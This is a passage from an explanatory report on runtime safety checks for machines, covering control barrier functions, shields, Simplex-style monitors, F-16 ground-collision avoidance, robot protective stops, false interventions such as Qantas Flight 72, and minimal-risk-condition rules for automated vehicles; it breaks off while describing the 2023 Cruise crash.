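where α (alpha) is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink at up to 20 metres per second, but a margin of 2 metres may shrink at only 2. When h reaches zero it may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For the car and the wall, a suitable h is the distance d to the wall minus the braking distance:

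h = d − v²/2b

The car approaches at speed v, and its acceleration a is the command that the filter can change. Distance shrinks at the rate v, and the braking distance grows at the rate va/b, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With b = 7 m/s² and α = 1 per second, a car that is still travelling at 20 metres per second faces these limits:

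| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 31.4 m | 4 m/s² |
| 48.6 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 40 m | 11.4 m | −3 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 28.6 m | 0 | −7 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the requested one. If the planner requests 2 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter passes the request unchanged, but at 40 metres it brakes at 3 m/s² instead. When the filter can change steering as well as braking, the computer finds the closest command by solving a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

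A larger α makes the filter intervene later. At 20 metres per second, it first forbids holding a steady speed at a distance of 68.6 metres if α is 0.5, 48.6 metres if α is 1, and 38.6 metres if α is 2. All three settings are safe in theory, but a smaller α gives a smoother stop and interferes more with normal driving.

A poorly chosen h can make the condition worthless. If a designer used the distance alone, h = d, with α at 1, the condition would allow a speed of 20 m/s at a distance of 20 metres, where the car can no longer stop in time. To keep satisfying the condition, the car would then have to brake at 20 m/s², which is harder than its brakes allow. The version that subtracts the braking distance avoids this problem because full braking always satisfies the condition while h is zero or more. A designer has to prove something similar for any machine, which is about as hard as finding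 the recoverable set for Simplex. The two methods can also be combined. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* mentions Simplex switching rules that engineers derive from control barrier functions.

### When the measured distance is wrong

All of this arithmetic depends on d, which comes from a sensor. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 metres. The filter keeps its calculated margin at zero or above, exactly as it should, but the car reaches the real wall while the calculated distance is still 5 metres. Its speed at that moment can be as high as

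u = √(2 × 7 × 5) ≈ 8.4 m/s

or 30 km/h. An error of 1 metre allows an impact at up to 3.7 metres per second. If the sensor misses the wall completely, the calculated margin stays large and the filter passes every command.

As with a plan checker, an allowance for the largest plausible error covers a measurement that is off by a metre or two, but no reasonable allowance covers a wall the sensor has missed.

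The assumed braking rate can be wrong too. If the road is wet and the car can brake at 3.5 m/s² instead of 7 m/s², a car that begins full braking at 28.6 metres will still be moving at 14 m/s when it hits the wall. Simplex has the same weakness because its recoverable set uses the same distance and braking rate.

### Shields for learned policies

Many learned systems choose from a list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "wait", instead of setting a continuous quantity like acceleration. The learned rule they use to choose is called a policy. A shield removes any action from the policy's options that would leave the machine without a safe next move, which is roughly what a barrier function does for a continuous controller.

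Picture a warehouse cart on a track divided into cells. In each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or leave it unchanged, and it then moves that many cells. The cart is moving at speed 3 with five free cells before a wall:

- If it speeds up to 4, it will have one free cell left. Stopping from speed 4 takes six more cells (3 + 2 + 1).
- If it stays at 3, it will have two free cells left, and stopping takes three.
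- If it slows to 2, it will have three free cells left, and stopping takes one.

Neither of the faster actions would hit the wall in this step, but both make a later collision unavoidable. The shield therefore allows only the third.

Engineers can calculate these lists in advance by working backwards. They mark every state in which the cart has crashed, then every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeat the second step until they find no more. If people or other carts are moving nearby, the engineers also mark any state from which every action might lead to a marked state, depending on how the others move. A shield can also work during training, so the policy can learn by trial and error without crashing.

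The result is exact for the model of the warehouse, but the number of states grows quickly. A cart with 1,000 possible positions and 10 speeds has 10,000 states. Adding three people, each with 1,000 possible positions, brings the total to ten trillion. Shields are therefore most practical when few things move near the machine, or when the model leaves out most of the detail. But if the model leaves out sliding and the real cart slides one cell too far on a slippery floor, the shield may have approved the action that caused the crash.

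### SOTER in a simulated city

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a city. They applied Simplex-style protection separately to its planner, low-level flight controller and battery-management software.

A check this late is useful because the flight controller can fail to follow a safe plan. The researchers sent a drone repeatedly between four points using the controller supplied with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The drone flew fast, overshot on some turns and strayed into obstacles, even though the planned route was clear and a plan checker would have found nothing wrong. The average trip took 10 seconds with the PX4 controller alone, 24 seconds with the verified controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them.

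The battery module returns control at a much higher charge than the level at which it takes control. It starts a landing when the greatest possible drain over the next two periods might leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height. It allows the mission to resume only when the charge is above 85%.

In the main test, a 104-hour simulation, the drone flew about 1,505 kilometres. A safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The complex controllers were still in charge more than 96% of the time, so the protection interfered little with normal flight.

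The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough for the drone to recover. If the 109 takeovers don't include these cases, as the description suggests, the safe controller failed to act in time in 34 of 143 emergencies, or almost a quarter.

The proof assumes that each controller runs on schedule. The simulation used ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee this, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that a Simplex system is safe only if the decision module and the safety controller run in every control cycle. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which enforces deadlines, would prevent such crashes. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that a fault in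 a real-time operating system can crash the safety controller.

The 109 takeovers probably prevented fewer than 109 crashes. The decision module takes over when some sequence of commands could lead to a collision, even if the complex controller isn't about to issue one, so some of the flights would probably have ended safely without it. Flying the same missions without SOTER would have shown how many, but the researchers report only shorter demonstrations without it.

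The simulated city was also an easy test. Every obstacle was stationary and on the map, there was no wind, and the software treated its estimates of the drone's position and speed as accurate. The researchers also flew SOTER on real drones, but they don't report crash or takeover counts for those flights. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) later adapted the framework to the Robot Operating System, a common software platform for robots, and tested it in simulation on a team of patrolling robots.

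### A last-moment check in fighter aircraft

The best record for a check of this kind belongs to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it over nearly three decades, and it entered US Air Force service in late 2014. Pilots under high g-forces can lose consciousness or their sense of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

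Auto GCAS is close to a Simplex design with the pilot as the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) identifies its safety controller as a preset roll and pull. According to Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

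Thuloweit also describes a trainee pilot who blacked out during a turn over the American Southwest in May 2016. He woke to hear his instructor radioing "recover" and saw the ground coming up fast. Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright.

In the most recent count, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The latest dated count that includes other aircraft is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, from The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The F-16 figure hasn't changed since then, so the company may be repeating an old total. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft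 and 12 pilots saved, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type.

Counting a "save" also involves some judgement about what the pilot would have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definitely a save. But there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a dive would have crashed, and a dozen saved aircraft are strong evidence that the system works. The Israeli air force is about to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that naval jets will get it too.

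### Waiting as long as possible

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up too readily would ruin training flights and combat missions. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a plan for certifying the technology in light aircraft, lists the design's three principles: "Do No Harm", "Do Not Interfere" and "Prevent Collisions". Harm means creating a risk of collision where there was none. Interference means a nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but the pilot didn't need it.

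LeClair and colleagues note that pilots often ignore or switch off warning systems that go off needlessly. A low nuisance rate is therefore part of what makes Auto GCAS effective, so the design delays the manoeuvre as long as it can while still clearing the ground. The pilot can also override it.

A violent manoeuvre makes a long delay possible. An aircraft that dives at angle γ (gamma) and speed v, and pulls up at n times the force of gravity, loses a height of about

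(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

before it levels out, ignoring the time it takes to roll and build up the pull. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a 5 g pull costs about 130 metres and a 2 g pull about 510. The aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, so the stronger pull lets the system wait almost four seconds longer. In those four seconds, a conscious pilot will usually have pulled up without help.

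Light aircraft are a harder case, since their autopilots generally stay below 2 g. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a NASA system tuned for a small Cessna. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, the system prevented 98.45% of collisions. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed over steep mountains. When the researchers ran the system on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, they found it would have activated unnecessarily at least once in 34% of them.

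Most of these activations occurred around airports, where pilots approach the ground deliberately, and practice landings were a particular problem. The software already suppressed activations near runways, but some flights still triggered them, and an unexpected pull-up at low height could itself be dangerous. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations in 61 hours of test flights with another version of NASA's software. Their sample is much smaller, but it suggests that better tuning can help. They also found that a choice of several escape routes reduces the need for a hard pull-up.

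### What an F-16 has that a car lacks

Auto GCAS avoids the weakness of the wall example because it doesn't have to detect the hazard. Mountains don't move, so the software can look them up if it knows the aircraft's position. A street map can include kerbs, walls and bridge supports in the same way, and a check could use it to refuse a command that would steer a car into a building. For people and vehicles, which a map can't include, the check needs live sensor data and is subject to its errors.

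The escape manoeuvre is also simpler for an aircraft than for a car. The space above a diving fighter is nearly always empty, so rolling upright and pulling up works almost everywhere. Braking is the nearest equivalent for a car, and it is usually the right choice for an obstacle straight ahead. It is less reliable when a lorry is close behind or the car is on a railway crossing. Swerving is safe only if the next lane is clear, which the check would have to establish in a fraction of a second.

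Auto GCAS avoids only one hazard, the ground. Its developers built a separate system to avoid collisions with other aircraft, then had to combine the two so that avoiding another jet would not send the aircraft into a hillside. Desai and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with SOTER, which protects each component separately. They left coordinated switching for future work, so SOTER doesn't handle cases where one module's takeover requires another to switch as well. A car on a city street has to avoid pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and kerbs at once, and moving away from one can mean moving towards another.

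Cars also spend most of their time close to things they must not hit. An F-16 at cruising height has kilometres to spare, while a car routinely passes within a metre or two of parked vehicles and people on the pavement. The Cessna results give some idea of what happens when a machine normally operates close to a hazard. The system was excellent at preventing crashes but would still have interfered with a third of ordinary flights.

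Engineers can recover some of the fighter's advantages by narrowing the task. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in Tempe, had its own sensors, watched for collisions ahead and responded only by braking. Protective stops in factories work where the employer can control the layout and the speed of the machines. Perception Simplex also responds only by braking, but even with this narrow task it needs a speed limit and often stops needlessly.

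## Protective stops for robots that work near people

A factory robot can have a simpler safety check than a car because the employer decides where the robot stands, how fast it moves and who may approach it. The usual check stops the robot when it detects that someone has entered an area or pressed a button. It doesn't read the robot's plan or identify the part in its gripper.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, break such a check into three parts:

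- **Detection.** An emergency-stop button or a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) sends a signal when someone presses the button or breaks a beam.
- **Evaluation.** A safety PLC, an industrial computer designed to catch its own faults, turns the signal into a stop command.
- **Reaction.** Two heavy switches called contactors cut the power to the motors. If one sticks, the other still works.

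None of these parts depends on the task software. An employer could replace that software with a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements, and the light curtain would work as before. The curtain would also stop the robot if a stray cardboard box crossed the beams, but that is tolerable where nothing is supposed to cross them.

Engineers can calculate how often such simple parts fail. For a standard Siemens emergency stop, Ding and colleagues, who work at the company, give 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use. This meets the highest of five grades in ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls. The learned monitors for self-driving cars are far less reliable. However, the figure counts only component failures, so it leaves out cases where a worker tapes over a sensor or an engineer puts the light curtain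 too close to the robot.

### Speed and separation monitoring

A fence keeps people out altogether. Speed and separation monitoring lets them share the space, provided the robot can always stop before anyone reaches it. According to Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, this is the job of external observer systems built into the robot's work area. The sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the robot must slow down or stop before it falls below a protective distance S:

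S = vh(Tr + Ts) + vr·Tr + B + C + Zd + Zr

Here vh and vr are the speeds of the person and the robot, Tr is the reaction time, Ts is the stopping time, and B is how far the robot travels while stopping. C allows for a hand reaching into the sensing area before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop:

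1. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the arm is still.
2. The arm covers 0.1 metres during the reaction time.
3. It covers another 0.15 metres while stopping.
4. The three allowances together add 0.3 metres.

The total is 1.19 metres. The person's travel and the arm's stopping distance make up two-thirds of it, and *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) reports that these two terms also dominate in practice. The calculation assumes the person walks at the standard speed of 1.6 metres per second, so someone who runs at the robot could reach it before it stops.

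A slower robot needs less room, because it stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. With the same braking rate and allowances, the distances are:

| Robot's speed | Stopping time | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.2 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.8 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.6 m |

The robot can slow down and keep working as someone approaches, which avoids many unnecessary stops. A simpler installation uses one fixed distance, calculated for the robot's highest speed and heaviest load.

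The formula resembles Mobileye's rule for following distances, but the braking figure is much easier to trust here because a factory engineer can measure how long the arm takes to stop with a known load. A car's software has to estimate how slippery the next stretch of road is.

That measurement can go out of date. If worn brakes raise the stopping time in the example from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds, the protective distance should grow to about 1.5 metres. A system still set to 1.2 metres would have no allowance left for reach and measurement error. Setting the zone 0.3 metres too small has almost the same effect. Either problem can occur without an electronic fault to trigger an alarm, since the sensor and the PLC do what the engineer configured them to do.

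Testing the whole system can catch such mistakes. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* describes a procedure for checking, with a high-speed camera, whether the robot keeps its distance in a set of hazardous situations. A pass covers only the brakes and zones as they were during the test, so someone has to repeat it as the machine ages.

### Power and force limiting

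The main alternative permits contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike. It doesn't depend on detecting a person before contact, so it still works when a camera has a blind spot. But it restricts the robot's speed and load. It also restricts the robot's tools, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper could cause a serious injury from a blade.

Speed and separation monitoring has fewer of these restrictions, according to Clara Vu of Veo Robotics in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*. Veo developed such systems, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the reasoning is sound. The method treats a robot as hazardous when moving and safe when stationary, so it allows no contact while the robot is moving.

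Both methods now come under ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 applies to manufacturers and Part 2 to the companies that install the robots. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the revision incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for people and robots working together.

According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than twenty. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, notes that a mandatory annex sets out how well these functions must perform. ANSI, the US standards institute, explains that the standard also divides robots into two classes with different requirements, specifies how to measure the maximum force a Class I robot can exert, and adds cybersecurity rules for cases where an attack could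 affect safety.

The revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". This is sensible, because the same arm can be safe in one job and dangerous in another.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

A stop that cuts power leaves a bolted-down arm in place but makes a walking robot fall over. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report that current humanoids average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight, and warn that a falling one could trap a small child or an elderly person. A robot of that height could land on someone more than 1.5 metres away, outside the 1.2-metre protective distance in the example.

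Industrial safety standards generally assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid can fall when its power is cut. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps it on until the machine has come to rest. A humanoid needs at least a category 1 stop. If it comes to rest upright, it also needs power afterwards to keep its balance, so the software that balances it becomes part of the safety function.

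*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes an early version of its humanoid robot, Digit, that fell if it lost contact with an added external safety controller. Agility then moved a safety PLC onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, so that a lost connection would lead to a controlled stop. The company still kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

### Stopping in mid-step

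Ding and colleagues built a test cell around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety PLC sent a stop command by radio, and a computer on the robot signaled the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill.

How long a two-legged robot takes to stop depends on when in its stride the command arrives. It can stop quickly if both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. Stopping too hard can also tip the robot over, so a slower stop is sometimes safer.

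The robot took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, and the researchers put the worst-case total, including detection and communication, at about 1.1 seconds. That total appears to include only the usual radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the robot has to wait for the 192-millisecond timeout that detects a lost connection, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, more than the 1.5-metre width of the robot's workspace, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

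The researchers cut communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. The researchers left full measurements of stopping distance and false alarms for later work.

They also do not claim that the complete system meets an industrial safety grade. The light curtain and PLC can be assessed by the usual methods, but the balancing software runs on an ordinary computer, and nobody has established how often it fails.

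### Predicting whether a stop will work

It helps to know in advance when a stop would fail. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict this. The states from which a stop works resemble the recoverable set in Simplex, but a G1 humanoid with 29 joints has far too many possible states to calculate that set exactly.

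The researchers recorded a real G1 taking an object from a conveyor, carrying it and putting it down. They then recreated moments from the recording in a simulator and triggered the stop at each one. They counted a moment as safe if the robot reached a stable standing posture, the equivalent of a vehicle's minimal risk condition, without falling or hitting anything. They then sampled more of the kinds of moment that the network got wrong.

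About 35% of the sampled moments were unsafe. Most failures in the simulation experiments were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stayed still, but its upper body hit something because the stop moved the arms to a default position without accounting for the surroundings. A stop that first drew the arms back from the conveyor might prevent many of these collisions, which would be better than predicting them.

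On five new recordings from the real robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but mistook 30% of the safe ones for unsafe. Those false alarms would stop the robot unnecessarily if the network controlled it, but Sun and colleagues have not yet connected it to the controls. In simulation, the network identified 88.8% of unsafe moments with normal floor grip but only 74.7% when the floor had more grip, which can make the robot tip over its feet in a hard stop.

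Sun and colleagues argue that the network can satisfy SIL 2, an industrial grade for safety functions, because its accuracy on unsafe moments can exceed 99%. This is unconvincing because the figures above 99% come from simulation, and the setting that reached 99.4% also rejected 38% of safe moments. A prediction score is also weak evidence of how often the complete stopping system would fail in service. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

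### Working without barriers

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

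Kneeling helps because the robot then has less far to fall. If it can hold that position without power, the last step can be an ordinary power cut. But the robot has to detect the person early enough to have time to kneel. Agility runs human detection on the robot itself, so the safety function now depends on perception, which can miss people. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about sharing a floor with people.

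An ordinary protective stop would work on a robot with a wheeled base that stays upright without power. Such a base can't climb stairs, but many factories and warehouses have flat floors.

### Standards for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. According to a proposal for the standard published by MTA, a British manufacturing association, existing standards don't suffice because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories.

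ISO lists the text as a committee draft under consultation. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a separate Part 2 covers the installation of robots for particular jobs. Novanta, a company involved in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Publication is therefore likely around mid-2028.

China is moving faster on some parts of the problem. It recently approved six national standards for humanoid robots, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a government draft proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028.

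The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, before the relevant ISO standards are ready. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that none of the five had been published when they were reviewed for a buyers' guide. Until they are, manufacturers will have to make their own case that a walking robot can stop safely.

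## What happens when a check intervenes

When a check intervenes, it changes what the machine does, and the new action can also cause harm. If the check is mistaken, a car may brake hard on a clear road and the lorry behind may hit it. Even when the check is right, the fallback can be dangerous, as when a protective stop makes a walking robot fall on someone. Designers who worry about needless interventions may also weaken the check until it misses real emergencies.

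### The arithmetic of false vetoes

Suppose a car's safety check runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million runs. The check runs 36,000 times an hour, so it intervenes wrongly about once every 28 hours. If a real need to intervene arises once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36 false interventions for each real one. For the two to be equally common, the check could give a false alarm only once in 36 million runs.

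Learned monitors for perception fall far short of this. At ten frames a second, the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested would raise more than two false alarms every second, even when set to catch only half of the perception system's misses.

A check with 36 false interventions for each real one may still be worth having, depending on how dangerous the false ones are. Suppose that every situation that needs intervention would end in a crash without the check, and that the check prevents all of these crashes. If a fraction p of the false interventions cause equally serious crashes, the check prevents one crash per 1,000 hours and causes 36p. It does more good than harm only if p is below 1/36, or about 2.8%. Full braking in dense traffic might well cause crashes more often than that, but light braking on an empty road would cause them far less often.

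Even a worthwhile check can be unpopular. A company with 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 360 false interventions and ten real ones daily. Passengers would complain about the false ones. Many of the real ones would look like ordinary braking, and nobody could be sure they had prevented a crash. If the company then made the check less sensitive, complaints would fall immediately, but the harm would show up only as an occasional crash.

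A system can reduce false interventions by waiting for several alarms in a row before it acts. Suppose a much worse check gives a false alarm in 1% of its runs. If the errors are independent, three false alarms in a row will occur about once in a million runs. Waiting for the second and third alarms takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

Errors tend to persist, because a reflection that causes one false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, three in a row will start in about 0.8% of runs, so the delay achieves almost nothing. Uber's action suppression was a longer delay with the same purpose, and in Tempe it took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

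A milder response is often a better compromise. If the car slows from 20 to 15 metres per second at the first alarm, its stopping distance falls from about 39 metres to 24, assuming a half-second reaction time and braking of 7 m/s². A false alarm delays the passengers by a few seconds. If the hazard is real, the car has gained 15 metres to confirm it. Slowing down works only if the alarm comes early enough, so it suits checks on perception and interpretation better than a last-moment check on commands.

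Regulators can also discourage oversensitive checks directly, and tests of automatic emergency braking include scenes in which the car should not brake.

### Qantas Flight 72

False interventions can do serious harm even when they are far rarer than in the car example. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth. To prevent a stall, its flight control computers monitored the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and could lower the nose if this angle became too large.

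Three units supplied the computers with flight data. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one unit began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later, the computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. The aircraft was not stalling, and the other two units were working correctly, as the ATSB had already established in an interim report.

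The computers had a filter for spikes. When one unit's angle-of-attack value jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live data. A single short spike would be over by then, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as a real measurement.

The spikes probably arose when the faulty unit combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. An altitude, for example, could reach the computers labelled as an angle.

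At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost all the unrestrained occupants to the ceiling. The flight recorder registered a peak vertical acceleration of −0.80 g, according to *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*. At that level, a loose passenger accelerates towards the ceiling at nearly 8 m/s² and covers a metre in about half a second.

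At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened. People not wearing belts were injured more often and more severely. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The protection was therefore about a million times less likely per hour to intervene wrongly, at least in this way, than the imaginary car check. It still injured at least 119 people within a few minutes. A designer has to consider how much harm one false intervention can do as well as how often it will happen.

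The 1.2-second hold was also a compromise, because a longer one would have filtered out more spikes but delayed the response to a real stall. A better design would have compared the suspect value with the other two units' values again before accepting it, since those were still correct. Airbus redesigned the filter after the accident, and the unit's manufacturer made the unit better at detecting such errors.

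### The minimal risk condition

Because a car can stop after a false alarm, while an airliner has to keep flying, regulations for automated vehicles centre on the minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre.

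The definition requires less than the name suggests, as Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a study of the Cruise crash. A stopped car may be less likely to crash than a moving one with a fault, but the definition doesn't require its risk to be the lowest possible. It also doesn't mention injuries to someone already in contact with the vehicle.

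Where a vehicle should stop depends on what has gone wrong. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in its definition, *Minimal risk condition*. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. The shuttle has less reason to keep moving because it is slow and can no longer properly detect what is ahead.

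ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Both need less from perception than pulling over does, because the car doesn't have to find a gap in the next lane. But the car may end up blocking traffic or stationary in front of vehicles travelling at motorway speed.

The EU regulation requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. The vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. From 20 metres per second, a vehicle braking at that rate stops in 5 seconds and 50 metres, compared with about 29 metres at 7 m/s². The gentler braking gives drivers behind more time to react, but the fallback has to begin earlier. A separate requirement covers emergency braking to avoid a collision.

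The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only when the cause of the manoeuvre has gone. Its self-checks or an operator, either in the vehicle or at a remote centre, can confirm this. After an accident, the system must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It cannot resume normal operation until an operator or self-checks confirm that it is in a safe operational state.

These rules leave two important gaps. Self-checks alone can be enough to let the vehicle drive on, although a car can have no faults and still have misinterpreted the scene. The rule for accidents also doesn't clearly forbid a car from stopping and then immediately pulling over to a better place.

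### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries of the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do.

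The regulation will bind the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a companion text for countries such as the United States and China as a non-binding template. In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force.

The drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. "Mitigated" is more accurate because it doesn't imply that the vehicle has found the safest option.

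The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The guidance lists several possible stopping places, including the current lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking spot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) also describes a separate proposal, in which the engineering body SAE notes that driverless systems must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

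This flexibility is reasonable, because no single manoeuvre suits a motorway, a tunnel and a crowded street. But it means that assurance depends mostly on the manufacturer's safety case, which must show, through structured argument and evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the companion text sets no numerical performance limits but requires a system to aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

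Other parts of the UN text are unfinished or weak. The first version does not address remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers would not have to report stops in unsafe locations, or conflicts with other road users on the way to them. This omission is serious because regulators need such reports to find out whether fallbacks work. Manufacturers would presumably still have to report a collision on other grounds.

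### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped on top of her, then started moving again and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman combined their findings into a timeline.

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the kerb lane. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. The woman entered the crosswalk on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

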